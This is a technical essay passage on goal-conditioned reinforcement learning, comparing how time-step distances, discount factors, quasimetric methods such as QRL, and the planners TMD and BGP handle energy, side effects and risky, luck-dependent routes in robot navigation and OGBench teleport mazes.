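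This is hard to detect because the sum is also a valid quasimetric. Two distances that each obey the triangle inequality still obey it when added, so by the value–quasimetric equivalence theorem the sum is the right cost-to-go for some environment, but not for this one. The time and energy of each step have to be combined before searching for the best route, as in QRL's constraint.

### The same line, driven harder

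A distance in time steps determines which route the robot takes and also how it moves along that route, and the way it moves can waste more than the choice of route.

Consider an object of mass 1 on a frictionless track. It has to move a distance D, starting and ending at rest, in a time T. Measure energy as the integral of squared force, which is a fair stand-in for the heat that an electric motor gives off, since force is roughly proportional to current and heat to current squared. Let u(t) be the force at time t. Because the object starts and ends at rest, the pushes and pulls cancel, so ∫u dt = 0. Because it covers a distance D, ∫(T/2 − t)u dt = D. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the integral of a product, then gives

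D² ≤ ∫(T/2 − t)² dt × ∫u² dt = (T³/12) × ∫u² dt.

The energy is therefore at least 12D²/T³. It equals this minimum when the force is proportional to T/2 − t, so the push is strongest at the start, falls to zero halfway, and then becomes braking that grows at the same rate. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives the same result by another method (it halves the integral, which gives 6D²/T³) and notes that, for design, this means doubling the available time divides the effort by eight.

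If only time matters, the force must have a limit, or the object could arrive arbitrarily quickly. With a limit of u_max, the fastest motion pushes at full force until halfway and then brakes at full force, taking 2√(D/u_max) in total. Control engineers call this *bang-bang* control. The textbook explains that the objective doesn't penalize larger forces, so there is never a reason to use less than the maximum.

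A user who prices energy at λ wants to minimise T + λ × 12D²/T³. Setting the derivative to zero gives

T = (36λD²)^(1/4).

*Ultrafast Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning via Differential Flatness* (Duong, Ramsey and colleagues, 2026) uses this trade-off in a motion planner for robot arms and other machines, but it puts the weight on time, so its weight corresponds to 1/λ. The table lists some motions for D = 1 and a maximum force of 1.

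| Duration | Energy | Peak force | λ for which this is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.45 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 114 |

(For λ between 0 and 1 the force limit gets in the way and the formula doesn't apply.)

Taking 22% longer than the fastest motion cuts the energy by 59%, and taking twice as long cuts it by more than 90%, so the first fifth or so of extra time saves far more energy per second than the rest. All four motions follow the same line on the floor, so a planner that chose only the route could not distinguish them. A goal-conditioned policy that minimises time steps always picks the fastest motion, in the first row.

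A rough guess at λ is nearly as good as the right value, because the best duration depends on the fourth root of λ. A user who misjudges λ by a factor of two gets a duration that is off by less than a fifth, and a weighted total of time and energy within about 5% of the minimum. Leaving energy out altogether is much worse. When λ is 7.1, the fastest motion has a total about three times the minimum.

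Leaving out time would be just as bad. If energy is the only cost, a longer duration is always better, because 12D²/T³ keeps falling towards zero as T grows, so no finite duration is optimal. Classical planners have included both costs for years. *Kinodynamic RRT* (2012), for example, defines the cost of a trajectory as its duration plus a weighted penalty on control effort.

People seem to count time as a cost too. *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement* (Berret, Castanier and colleagues, 2018) asked 38 people to point at targets with an outstretched arm at a comfortable pace. It modelled effort mainly as the integral of squared torque at the shoulder. In models of this kind, effort falls as a movement takes longer, so effort alone would predict slower movements than people make, and a positive cost of time has to account for the difference. Average speeds ranged from 20 to 84 degrees per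 second. About 72% of the variation in the study's measure of briskness was between people rather than between one person's repeated attempts. The arm's inertia did not significantly predict who moved briskly, but proneness to boredom did, though it explained only 11% of the differences. If the model is right, people differ considerably and fairly consistently in how they trade time against effort, even when pointing, so a single exchange rate chosen by an engineer would not suit everyone.

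A robot that takes longer to finish a job uses more energy on its computers and sensors, which draw power until the job is done. *Rethinking Energy Management for Autonomous Ground Robots on a Budget* (2025) reports that when the energy budget was low, settings that let the robot drive faster reduced its total energy use, because the trip took less time. A constant power draw p adds pT to the energy of the moving mass, and the duration that uses the least energy becomes finite, at (36D²/p)^(1/4).

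### How much energy can the fastest route waste?

That constant draw is also the basis of the best argument for counting time steps. Suppose every step uses at least e_min and at most e_max units of energy, with e_min above zero. If the fastest route to the goal has n steps, it uses at most n × e_max. Every other route has at least n steps and so uses at least n × e_min. The fastest route therefore uses at most

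e_max / e_min

times the least possible energy. If a robot's electronics draw 50 watts whatever it does, and its motors draw anything from 0 to 50 watts on top, then no route or style of driving can beat the fastest one by more than a factor of two.

In the table of routes, energy per step ranges from 0.6 to 5, so the bound is about 8.3. The fastest route uses 30 units of energy, 2.5 times the minimum of 12. The bound is loose because it covers the worst case, in which every step of the fastest route is on a ramp and some equally short route has no ramps.

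The same proof works for the user's combined total, time + λ × energy. The fastest route's total is at most (1 + λe_max)/(1 + λe_min) times the lowest possible total. At λ = 1 this bound is 3.75, while the actual ratio is 40 to 28, or about 1.4. For a user in a hurry, λ is small and the bound is close to 1. This is a respectable guarantee for a distance that wasn't designed to account for energy, and it requires no extra work.

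But it depends entirely on e_min. An object that coasts without friction uses no energy in some steps, so the waste in the moving-mass example has no limit. e_min can also be negative. Zöllner and colleagues found that a warehouse crane returns more energy than it uses on many downward trips, which makes the ratio meaningless.

The argument also fails for risk, because a step can be free of risk, and the argument would then require dividing by a minimum of zero. Route A's risk is 40 times route C's, but if C were perfectly safe, no multiple of its risk would be as large as A's. Risk can still be bounded in absolute terms. If no step carries a risk above r, then a route of n steps carries a risk of at most n × r, and the fastest route has the smallest n. This bound is useful when every step's risk is tiny. In a warehouse with one unguarded stairwell, r is the risk of a step taken right beside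 the stairwell, so the bound is too high to be useful.

### Gaps measured in machines

A time distance ignores energy use, even when saving energy wouldn't make the trip any longer. A stacker crane, which fetches pallets in a high warehouse, moves sideways and upwards at once with two separate drives. One drive usually needs less time than the other, so it can run more slowly without delaying the load. Zöllner and colleagues kept the busier drive at its fastest and computed the most efficient motion for the other. On upward trips this saved an average of 5.65% of the energy used when both drives run at full speed. Both motions have the same time distance, so which one a policy learns depends on incidental details of training.

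Legged robots show the same thing on a larger scale. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Kotecha, Nair and Kolathaya, 2025) simulated the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with different gaits. At 1 metre per second, its energy use per unit of distance ranged from 0.77 to 1.29 depending on the gait, so the worst gait used about two-thirds more energy than the best to cover the same distance in the same time. When the robot trotted, its energy use per unit of distance hardly changed between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second, and pronking (jumping with all four feet at once) became more efficient at higher speeds. For a robot like this, a user would gain more from control over the gait than over the speed.

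With other machines, the user does have to give up time to save energy. On one path in the ground-robot experiments, a controller that made fuller use of its energy budget was 7.5% faster than an energy-saving one and used 8.25% more energy. Kim and colleagues tested a real electric car among simulated traffic. Software that chose the car's speed and lane used up to 24% less energy for motion than a human driver did, but the trips took longer. They also cite a test on real roads in which another controller saved 31% but also lengthened the trips. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) plots consumption against travel time, in 0.1-second increments, for several driving scenarios. In every scenario, consumption is high at the shortest travel times, as it is for the moving mass.

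Choosing a route can involve the same trade-off. Google Maps has offered drivers in the United States a low-carbon route since 2021. In *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that such routes usually save emissions by adding travel time. They simulated commuting in six American cities and concluded that eco-routing is already inefficient in some of them, measured by the emissions it saves relative to the time it adds. So in a congested city, the faster route may be a sensible default even for someone who cares about carbon.

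These gaps are mostly between 5% and 70%, far less than the factor of ten between the fastest motion of the moving mass and one that takes twice as long. One reason is that real machines have friction and a constant power draw. Another is that hardly any of these comparisons start from the fastest possible behaviour. A human driver in traffic doesn't minimise the time to the next junction, as a policy trained on a time distance is trained to do. The crane study does start from the fastest motion, but it considers only savings that don't add time. So the measured figures probably understate what a user of a time-optimal policy would save by giving up a little speed.

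### Costs that nobody priced

*Side effects* are changes an agent makes to its surroundings that have nothing to do with its goal. Unlike energy use, which a meter can record, they often go unrecorded until someone complains. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems in the field, argues that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may amount to indifference about all the others. An agent that optimises it may then cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. With a time distance, that advantage is a single step. If pushing through a stack of boxes gets the robot to the shelf one step sooner than going round, the learned policy will push through them, however little the user cares about that step.

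The same paper suggests that side effects will be harmful on average, because they disturb surroundings that people may have arranged to suit themselves. It also notes that side effects are similar across tasks (knocking over furniture is bad for nearly all of them), so it makes more sense to look for a general remedy than to have each designer handle them case by case. The argument for a general remedy is especially strong in reward-free pretraining, where there is no task yet and so no designer to consider its side effects.

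Leaving out considerations other than time does harm in some cases but not others. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents on rewards that differed slightly from the true ones, including some that gave the right considerations the wrong weights. In a traffic simulation, making the penalty on lane changes too small caused the true reward to drop suddenly as the models grew more capable, while making the penalty on acceleration too small didn't lower it. A distance in time steps is an extreme case of wrong weights, because it gives everything except time a weight of zero. The sudden drop is a reason not to assume that a more capable agent will behave well because a less capable one did.

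Adding one more term to the objective can also shift the harm to something the objective still omits. When a stacker crane lowers a heavy load over a long distance, its lifting gear releases more energy than the horizontal drive needs. When Zöllner and colleagues optimized the motion to waste as little of this energy as possible, the solution started and stopped the horizontal drive several times during the descent to use up the excess. They rejected this solution because of the wear and vibration, which the objective did not include.

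Since no list of side effects to penalise will be complete, some researchers have looked for a penalty that doesn't need one. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, penalised an agent for changing how well it could pursue a different, randomly generated objective. With just one such objective, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) offers an explanation of why this kind of penalty makes sense. If an agent will learn what people want only after some delay, it should keep a wide range of plausible objectives within reach until then.

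A goal-reaching agent pretrained without rewards already has a measure of what it can reach, namely its distance to every other state. If a robot smashes a glass, every state in which the glass is whole becomes infinitely far away. An engineer could penalize the robot for such increases in distance without anticipating broken glasses specifically. But a penalty based on distance in time steps covers only damage that makes some state slower or impossible to reach, and much wear does neither. For example, a robot with a bearing halfway through its life can still reach every shelf in the same number of steps as before.

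## How does the discount factor trade speed against the chance of arriving?

A robot with a worn bearing can still reach the shelf, but one that has fallen on the ramp may never get there. All three routes can end in such a fall, so the expected number of steps is infinite for each, whether the risk is 4% (route A) or 0.1% (route C). Expected time is therefore no basis for choosing between them.

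*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) describes the same problem for climbers on Everest. Every plan carries some risk of death, so if death has an infinite cost, every plan has an infinite expected cost. The paper suggests maximising the chance of success first and using cost only to break ties. For the warehouse robot, this rule always picks route C. It would also pick a 20,000-step route if its risk were 0.09%, which few users would want.

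Their other suggestion is to give failure a finite penalty. Someone who misses a concert loses only the price of the ticket, so chartering a jet to be sure of getting there makes no sense. If a fall is as bad as a delay of D steps, the robot can add D times the probability of falling to the length of each route. However, a state from which success is still possible can have an expected cost above D, which makes it worse than having failed already. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and accept the penalty D as soon as the expected cost of continuing is at least D.

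Goal-reaching methods usually avoid infinite averages with a discount factor γ. Arriving after T steps is worth γ^T and never arriving is worth 0, so the average, E[γ^T], is always finite. The discount also implicitly sets a penalty for failure. Maximising E[γ^T] is equivalent to minimising the expected total penalty when each step until arrival is penalised by 1 and later penalties are discounted. A trip that never arrives then has a total penalty of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, never arriving is as bad as 100 undiscounted steps.

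### Does the triangle inequality survive chance?

Wang and colleagues state that optimal goal-reaching values form a quasimetric in any environment, including stochastic ones. In *Learning Temporal Distances*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say that earlier temporal distances fail in stochastic environments and don't obey the triangle inequality. The two claims are about different quantities, so they don't contradict each other.

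Wang and colleagues' claim is about the expected total cost under the best policy. The usual argument for the triangle inequality still holds when outcomes are random, since the expected costs of two legs add up just as certain costs do. But the inequality is only informative if the expected costs are finite. When every trip to the shelf might end in a fall, the distance to the shelf is infinite from everywhere else, and the triangle inequality holds only trivially because both sides are infinite.

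Many earlier methods instead used recorded trips to estimate the average number of steps between two states, counting only trips that got from one to the other. *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Akella, 2023) shows that this average can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose an agent moves from its start to state X or state Y with even odds. From X, it reaches the goal in one more step half the time and otherwise gets stuck. From Y, it always reaches the goal in two more steps. The average is 1 step from the start to X and 1 step from X to the goal, but about 2.7 steps from the start to the goal, because half of the trips through X never reach the goal and so aren't counted. Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to these averages because they are not optimal costs.

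Myers and colleagues also say it is unclear whether QRL's distance obeys the triangle inequality in stochastic environments. The network's structure guarantees that it does, so the doubt can only be about what the distance measures outside the deterministic environments that QRL assumes.

### The successor distance

Myers and colleagues propose a distance that can stay finite when trips sometimes fail and that still obeys the triangle inequality. It starts from the chance of finding the agent at the goal at a random future moment. Draw a number of steps K so that K = k has probability (1 − γ)γ^k, and let P(g | s) be the probability that an agent following some policy from s is at g after K steps. The *successor distance* is

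d(s, g) = min over policies of log [P(g | g) / P(g | s)].

Without the numerator, the distance from the goal to itself might not be zero, because an agent that starts at the goal may have left it by the random moment.

The formula becomes much simpler when written in terms of T, the time of first arrival, with T infinite if the agent never arrives. The agent can be at g after K steps only if it has arrived by then, and K is at least T with probability γ^T. The draw also has no memory: if K is at least T, the number of steps left over has the same distribution that K had at the start. From the moment of arrival, then, the chance of being at g is just P(g | g). This gives

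P(g | s) = E[γ^T] × P(g | g),

and after dividing,

d(s, g) = min over policies of −log E[γ^T].

What the agent does after arriving cancels out, so it doesn't affect the distance. If a trip always takes exactly n steps, the distance is n × log(1/γ), the same rescaled step count as in Zheng and colleagues' multistep method.

To see why the triangle inequality holds, suppose the robot follows the best policy for reaching a waypoint w and, once there, switches to the best policy for reaching g. The two legs take T₁ and T₂ steps. What happens after w doesn't depend on how the robot got there, so

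E[γ^(T₁ + T₂)] = E[γ^T₁] × E[γ^T₂].

The best policy for g does at least as well as this combination. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g). Myers and colleagues prove this for environments with discrete states.

A detour through a waypoint can look very long if the agent might miss the waypoint. In one example, an agent always reaches its goal in two steps, but passes through one of two intermediate states with equal probability. The distance by way of either state is longer by log 2, because the agent misses that state half the time. With γ = 0.99, that is equivalent to 69 extra steps. The distance becomes infinite when there is no chance of arriving, as for a robot on the floor that can't get up.

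### What one step is worth

Consider a route that takes n steps and has a probability p of a failure that ends the trip. The value of arriving is γ^n and the chance of arriving is 1 − p, so E[γ^T] = (1 − p)γ^n and the length of the route is

n × log(1/γ) + log(1/(1 − p)).

The location of the failure on the route doesn't matter, because a trip that never arrives is worth 0. When γ is close to 1 and p is small, the length is approximately n(1 − γ) + p, so one extra step adds about as much length as an extra 1 − γ of failure probability. The table applies the exact formula to the robot's three routes and divides by log(1/γ) to express each length as an equivalent number of risk-free steps.

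| γ | Risk worth taking to save one step | Route A | Route B | Route C | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 percentage point | 14.1 | 15.0 | 20.1 | A |
| 0.995 | 0.5 points | 18.1 | 16.0 | 20.2 | B |
| 0.999 | 0.1 points | 50.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | C |

Route A is the shortest for any γ below about 0.992, and route C is the shortest for any γ above about 0.9985. These values are close together, and a programmer could easily move from one to the other while trying to get training to work.

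Akella gives an example in which the trade-off can be calculated exactly. An agent can either try to reach the goal in one step, with probability q of success and no second attempt, or reach it for certain in two steps. The values of these options are qγ and γ², so the agent should take the risk whenever q is greater than γ.

Discounting by γ is equivalent to having the process stop with probability 1 − γ at every step, a standard result stated in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012). *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) similarly treats a discounted objective as the chance of arriving before a random deadline. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 therefore behaves as if each step carried a 1% risk of ending the trip, and so it will accept nearly that much real risk to avoid a step.

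People rarely set γ with real risks in mind. *C-Learning* (2020) observes that a γ near 1 encourages safe policies and a γ near 0 fast ones, but that people typically choose a value near 1 to avoid discounting distant rewards too heavily. The chosen values still vary a good deal. With the multistep method's 0.995, the robot would take route B. Wang and colleagues used 0.95 when they ran Q-learning with a quasimetric network on MountainCar. At that value, saving one step offsets about 5 percentage points of added risk. This was harmless because their car could not fail permanently, but in the warehouse the robot would take the ramp even if the risk there were 19%.

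The exchange rate also depends on how long a time step lasts. Suppose an engineer sends the robot commands twice as often, so that the three routes now take 20, 28 and 40 steps, but leaves γ at 0.995. The robot and the building haven't changed, but the shortest route is now A instead of B. To keep the same trade-off per second, the engineer must replace γ with its square root, about 0.9975.

### A taste for gambles on arrival time

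Discounting also changes how an agent treats uncertainty about when it will arrive. Suppose the robot can take a goods lift that gets it to the shelf in 1 step or 39 steps with even odds, and it can't tell which until it has committed itself. The mean is 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, however,

E[γ^T] = (0.9 + 0.9³⁹)/2 ≈ 0.458,

which is the value of a certain trip of about 7.4 steps. The robot would therefore choose the lift over a corridor that always takes 8 steps.

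This happens because the value of arriving falls steeply at first as the delay grows, and then levels off. Arriving at once is worth a lot, but arriving after 39 steps is already worth so little that a longer delay could hardly make it worse. Even if the slow lift never arrived, the gamble would be worth as much as a certain arrival in 7.6 steps. At this γ, the robot would therefore choose an even chance of never reaching the shelf over a safe route that takes 8 steps.

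For a given mean arrival time, uncertainty can only make a route look shorter. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which Akella uses to relate the discounted objective to expected time: E[γ^T] is at least γ raised to the mean of the arrival time T. When γ is close to 1, the reduction in steps is roughly half the variance of T multiplied by log(1/γ). The lift counts as 18.2 steps at γ = 0.99 and 19.8 at γ = 0.999, so the effect is small at the settings in the table unless arrival times vary widely.

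Some users might prefer the gamble, because if the shelf closes in 5 steps, an even chance of making it is better than none. But a user whose robot has to meet a conveyor belt on schedule would probably prefer a regular arrival time, and no setting of γ favours a regular arrival time over an irregular one with the same mean. A user also can't make the agent more urgent without making it favour gambles more strongly, because both depend on γ.

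It's therefore misleading to describe the successor distance as an average time. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for visiting states far from those it has already seen. It defines temporal distance as the expected number of steps between two states, but measures it with the successor distance of the agent's current policy. Confusing the two probably matters little for exploration, which needs only a rough idea of what is far away, but it would matter to someone choosing between the lift and the corridor.

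### Could the user set the discount factor?

If γ is an exchange rate, the user could choose it, but the engineer needs that choice before training. A user could reasonably say how many steps of delay would be as bad as a fall, and the engineer could turn an answer of 200 steps into γ = 0.995.

A trained distance combines speed and risk in one number, and no formula can separate them afterwards. With γ = 0.99, a certain trip of 14 steps has the same length as a 10-step trip with a 3.9% risk of failure. With γ = 0.999, the certain trip still has length 14, but the risky one has length of about 50. A distance learned with γ = 0.99 therefore can't be converted into the distance for γ = 0.999 without knowing which trip it describes.

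The distance does limit the risk somewhat. *SUN* (2026) proves that the chance of arriving within n steps is at least E[γ^T] − γ^(n+1), whether or not the environment involves chance. For route A with γ = 0.99, E[γ^T] is 0.87, so the robot has at least an 87% chance of arriving eventually and at least a 43% chance within 83 steps. Both bounds are correct but weak, since the robot actually has a 96% chance of arriving within 10 steps. They are too loose for a user with fragile cargo, who needs to know whether the risk is 4% or 0.1%.

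Retraining for each user would solve the conversion problem, but cautious users need γ very near 1, where learning is harder. *C-Learning* explains why with the example of an agent on a grid whose mistaken first move adds two steps to its path. The mistake multiplies the value by γ², a loss of about 2% when γ = 0.99 and 0.2% when γ = 0.999. A user who would accept 10 extra steps to reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points needs γ = 0.9999, which reduces the loss to 0.02%. The network's estimation errors have to be smaller than that, or the agent will wander. Converting the values into steps doesn't help, because it magnifies the errors along with the differences.

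Akella found signs of this on a simulated driving task. One agent, trained without rewards to maximise its discounted chance of being at the target, reached it in 85% of attempts and took 37.5 steps. Another, rewarded only on arrival, succeeded in 80% and took 59.3 steps. A third, rewarded at every step for progress, always succeeded and took 20.1 steps, close to the 18.5 needed by a planner with full knowledge of the car's dynamics. Akella concludes that discounting alone gives too little incentive to hurry in practice. But the slower agents were also less reliable, so they had learned the task less well rather than traded speed for safety. The three agents also differed in more than their incentive to hurry, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in performance was due to discounting.

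Another option is to make γ an input to the network, so that one round of training covers many users. *C-Learning* considers this but argues that the values would still have to be just as accurate. It uses a limit on the number of steps as the input instead.

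## Why can shortest-path distances favour routes that succeed only by luck?

The discount factor sets how much risk an agent should accept to save a step, but this helps only if the learned distance reflects that risk. QRL's distance measures how long the agent takes to reach the goal when every chance event goes in its favour, so it leaves out the risk.

Suppose an agent can either walk to its goal, which takes 40 steps and always works, or enter a portal 3 steps away. A third of the time, the portal takes the agent in one step to a spot 2 steps from the goal. Otherwise it drops the agent into a pit with no way out. A lucky trip through the portal takes 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 steps.

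If the log contains a single lucky jump, QRL constrains it the same way as a step along a corridor, so the learned distance from start to goal is 6. The walk therefore looks more than six times as long as the portal route.

Recorded failures don't correct this. A jump into the pit adds a constraint as well, but it only limits the distance from the portal to the pit. Since the goal is infinitely far from the pit, the constraint has no effect on the distance from the portal to the goal. In theory, the log could contain one lucky jump and 10,000 failures, and the distance would still be 6. (In practice, QRL limits only the average squared overshoot, so the network can stretch a very rare transition. If lucky jumps made up one in 10,000 of all transitions, they could overshoot by up to 25 steps, but only by using up the whole allowance.)

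### The minimum action distance

In *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025) define the *minimum action distance* from s to g as the smallest number of steps after which some policy has a non-zero probability of being at g. They prove that it is the largest function that satisfies the triangle inequality, is 0 from any state to itself, and is at most 1 for every transition that can happen. These are QRL's conditions with a step cost of 1, so in an environment with random transitions, QRL's ideal solution is the minimum action distance.

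Some policy achieves this distance when outcomes are certain, but when they involve chance, the distance is only a lower bound on the number of steps. It depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Steccanella and colleagues count this as an advantage because the distance stays correct when the probabilities change. But it also means that the goal would be 6 steps away whether the portal worked one time in three or one time in a million.

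This optimism is often harmless. One of their test environments is a grid in which a move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was. If every move works 90% of the time, the expected length of each route is its minimum length divided by 0.9, so the ranking of routes doesn't change. The optimism can also lead to the right choice when the distance is far too low. If the portal's failures returned the agent to the start instead of dropping it into a pit, the agent would fail twice on average, at 4 steps each, before making the 6-step trip. The expected total would be 14 steps, more than twice the distance of 6 but still shorter than the walk. The optimism does the most harm when failure is permanent, because the agent can't try again.

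The successor distance accounts for the portal's odds of success, which the shortest-path distance of 6 leaves out. With γ = 0.99, the successor distance is 1.16 for the portal and 0.40 for the walk, equivalent to guaranteed trips of 115 and 40 steps, so the agent walks. With γ below about 0.968, the agent would take the portal, but that would reflect how heavily the user discounts delay, since the distance would still include the portal's odds correctly.

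### Luck and choice

Methods without QRL's constraint can make the same mistake. HIQL (the hierarchical method with an ordinary network) and GCIVL (the simpler method it builds on) both learn values from pairs of consecutive states. To estimate the value of the best recorded action instead of the average one, they use *expectile regression*, which penalises an estimate more for being too low than for being too high. But a pair of states doesn't show whether the agent reached the second through a good action or through luck.

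Expectile regression weights the squared error by κ, a number between 0.5 and 1, when the estimate is too low, and by 1 − κ when it is too high. For a portal that works a third of the time, κ = 0.9 puts 82% of the weight on the good outcome, so the learned value is about what it should be for a portal that works four times in five.

In principle, the remedy is to value a state by the best action the agent can choose there, but to average over the outcomes of each action, because the agent doesn't control them. A related method, GCIQL, does this by learning a value for each action with an ordinary average and applying the lopsided penalty only across actions.

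### The teleport mazes

Park and colleagues built this problem into their benchmark, OGBench. Its teleport maze is the same size as its large maze but contains black holes that instantly send the agent to one of three exits at random. One of the exits is a dead end. They say the agent should learn to avoid the black holes without being "optimistically biased" by lucky outcomes. They add that virtually any real environment involves chance, because the agent never observes everything that matters. For example, a warehouse robot that can't sense a wet patch on the floor will sometimes slip, and its log won't show why.

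The table gives success rates (%) for the point and the four-legged ant. *Imitation* copies the recorded behaviour. *Contrastive RL* learns which states tend to follow a given state and action, so it averages over the outcomes in the log. The last two columns show results for two newer methods, Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD) and Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP), from *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). The other columns are Park and colleagues' results.

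| Maze and data | Imitation | GCIVL | QRL | Contrastive RL | HIQL | TMD | BGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, large, navigate | 29 | 45 | 86 | 39 | 58 | 34 | 96 |
| Point, teleport, navigate | 25 | 45 | 4 | 24 | 18 | 28 | 99 |
| Point, teleport, stitch | 31 | 44 | 9 | 4 | 34 | 29 | 98 |
| Ant, large, navigate | 24 | 16 | 75 | 83 | 91 | 82 | 90 |
| Ant, teleport, navigate | 26 | 39 | 35 | 53 | 42 | 27 | 90 |
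| Ant, teleport, stitch | 31 | 39 | 24 | 31 | 36 | 29 | 92 |
| Ant, teleport, explore | 2 | 32 | 2 | 20 | 34 | 50 | 93 |

(Bae and colleagues print 45% and 44% for contrastive RL on the two point teleport datasets. Those are exactly GCIVL's scores in the original benchmark, so this looks like a copying mistake.)

QRL's success rate with the point agent drops from 86% in the large maze to 4% in the teleport maze, with the same kind of data. Park and colleagues attribute such drops to optimistic bias in methods such as QRL and HIQL, which don't learn a separate value for actions. They describe contrastive RL as generally robust, probably because it learns from whole recorded trips.

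The bias is real, but it can't fully explain QRL's 4% score. GCIVL also learns no separate value for actions, yet it scores 45% in both point mazes, and GCIQL, which does learn one, scores only 24% in the point teleport maze with navigate data. Bae and colleagues report that plans through the black holes succeed about a third of the time, so an agent that took that risk on every trip should score far above 4%. The network may also fit the distance poorly where it changes abruptly at the edge of a black hole.

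That success rate of one in three also means that middling scores in this maze may come from taking routes that succeed only by luck. Bae and colleagues varied the number of black holes from zero to four (the original maze has two). With stitch data, HIQL failed to reach the goal when the maze had no black holes, but succeeded about 33% of the time when it had them. Adding these hazards raised its score because the benchmark measures only whether the agent reaches the goal.

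The benchmark counts one failure whether an agent gets trapped in the dead end or never moves. A warehouse owner would much rather have a robot that stopped and waited than one that fell down a stairwell. The benchmark also doesn't measure damage, energy or wear, so even a score of 99% shows only that the agent nearly always reaches the goal.

### Planning around the branches

Bae and colleagues call a route that looks good only because of a few lucky trips a *path mirage*. BGP avoids such routes by checking everything that happened after an agent reached a given place.

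BGP first finds the places where recorded trips diverge. A Transformer, the type of network used in language models, predicts the next five actions and states from each recorded state. BGP takes the states where these predictions are most uncertain (the top 1% for the ant's teleport navigate and stitch data) and groups them into clusters. One recorded state from each cluster becomes a landmark, for a total of 50 to 200.

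BGP then builds two graphs on the same landmarks. The first supplies a distance d to the goal by adding up short-range value estimates along the shortest path. That distance can still be optimistic, since its shortest path may run through a black hole. The second graph prices the move from landmark v to landmark w as

the average of d(s′, g) − d(s, g),

where s is a state near v and s′ is a state in one of the regions that recorded trips entered after w. A move is cheap if the agent tends to end up nearer the goal whichever branch it follows. (The published formula replaces negative values with 0. The description of the planner keeps them and adds a constant to every edge so that none is below 0.)

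In the portal example, recorded trips went from the portal either to a spot 2 steps from the goal or into the pit, where d is infinite. The average is therefore infinite, so BGP deletes the edge and plans the 40-step walk. BGP then gives HIQL the landmarks on this route one at a time as waypoints. Because HIQL travels only between nearby landmarks, BGP trains it on short stretches of the log that cross just a few cluster boundaries. This *segmented learning* keeps errors in the values from building up over long trips.

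Bae and colleagues tested each part by removing or replacing it, averaging the results over the ant's teleport navigate and stitch data.

| Version of BGP | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 91.2 |
| Uncertainty over one step instead of five | 86.7 |
| No segmented learning | 84.4 |
| Landmarks chosen at random | 69.4 |
| Distance taken directly from the value network | 46.8 |
| Ordinary edge cost | 44.3 |

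With the ordinary edge cost, which is the estimated distance between two landmarks, BGP does hardly better than HIQL alone. A graph of landmarks is therefore not enough, and the edge cost makes the biggest difference. BGP's success rate stayed high as the number of black holes varied. With four black holes and stitch data, it was about 90%, roughly 10 points above the version without segmented learning.

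The scores in both tables come from the best settings that Bae and colleagues found for each dataset. On the ant's teleport navigate data, a single arbitrary setting has an expected score of 65%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 88%, and reaching an expected 80% took 35 evaluations. Even 65% is higher than the tuned competitors' scores on that dataset. But someone tuning BGP on a real robot would risk losing the robot in each evaluation.

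BGP also goes to the opposite extreme, ruling out an edge if there is any chance that it leads to an infinite distance. An average that includes an infinite distance is itself infinite, so the edge is ruled out whether one agent in a thousand falls into a pit or two in three do. If the warehouse robot's log contained a fall on each of the three routes to the shelf, the definition would rule out all of them, although their risks range from 4% to 0.1%. It would not help a user willing to accept a small risk choose a route.

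BGP also fails to distinguish luck from choice, because its Transformer predicts actions as well as their results. An ordinary junction where recorded robots turned both ways therefore counts as a branching point. If some of those robots went into a stairwell, BGP may avoid the junction altogether, even though the next robot could turn the other way. This mistake is safer than QRL's, but it could lead to long detours.

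### A distance that averages over chance

TMD, from *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), is designed to learn the optimal successor distance, so it should be able to trade off a small risk against a long detour. It starts from a contrastive estimate of the successor distance for the recorded behaviour, then imposes three conditions that turn this estimate into the distance for the best behaviour.

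The network's structure guarantees the triangle inequality. The next condition, *action invariance*, sets the distance from a state s to the pair (s, a) to 0, because choosing an action takes no time. Together, these give

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, (s, a)) + d((s, a), g) = d((s, a), g) for every action a,

so a state is never further from the goal than its best action is. The last condition handles chance:

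exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γ × the average of exp(−d(s′, g)) over the possible next states s′.

When the agent steps into the portal, a third of the outcomes leave it 2 steps from the goal, where exp(−d) is γ². The rest leave it in the pit, where exp(−d) is 0. The right-hand side is therefore γ³/3, which is about 0.32 when γ = 0.99 and gives a distance of 1.13. TMD assumes that the agent chooses the best actions, but it averages over their chance outcomes. Unlike in QRL, each failed jump therefore lowers the average and makes the portal look further from the goal.

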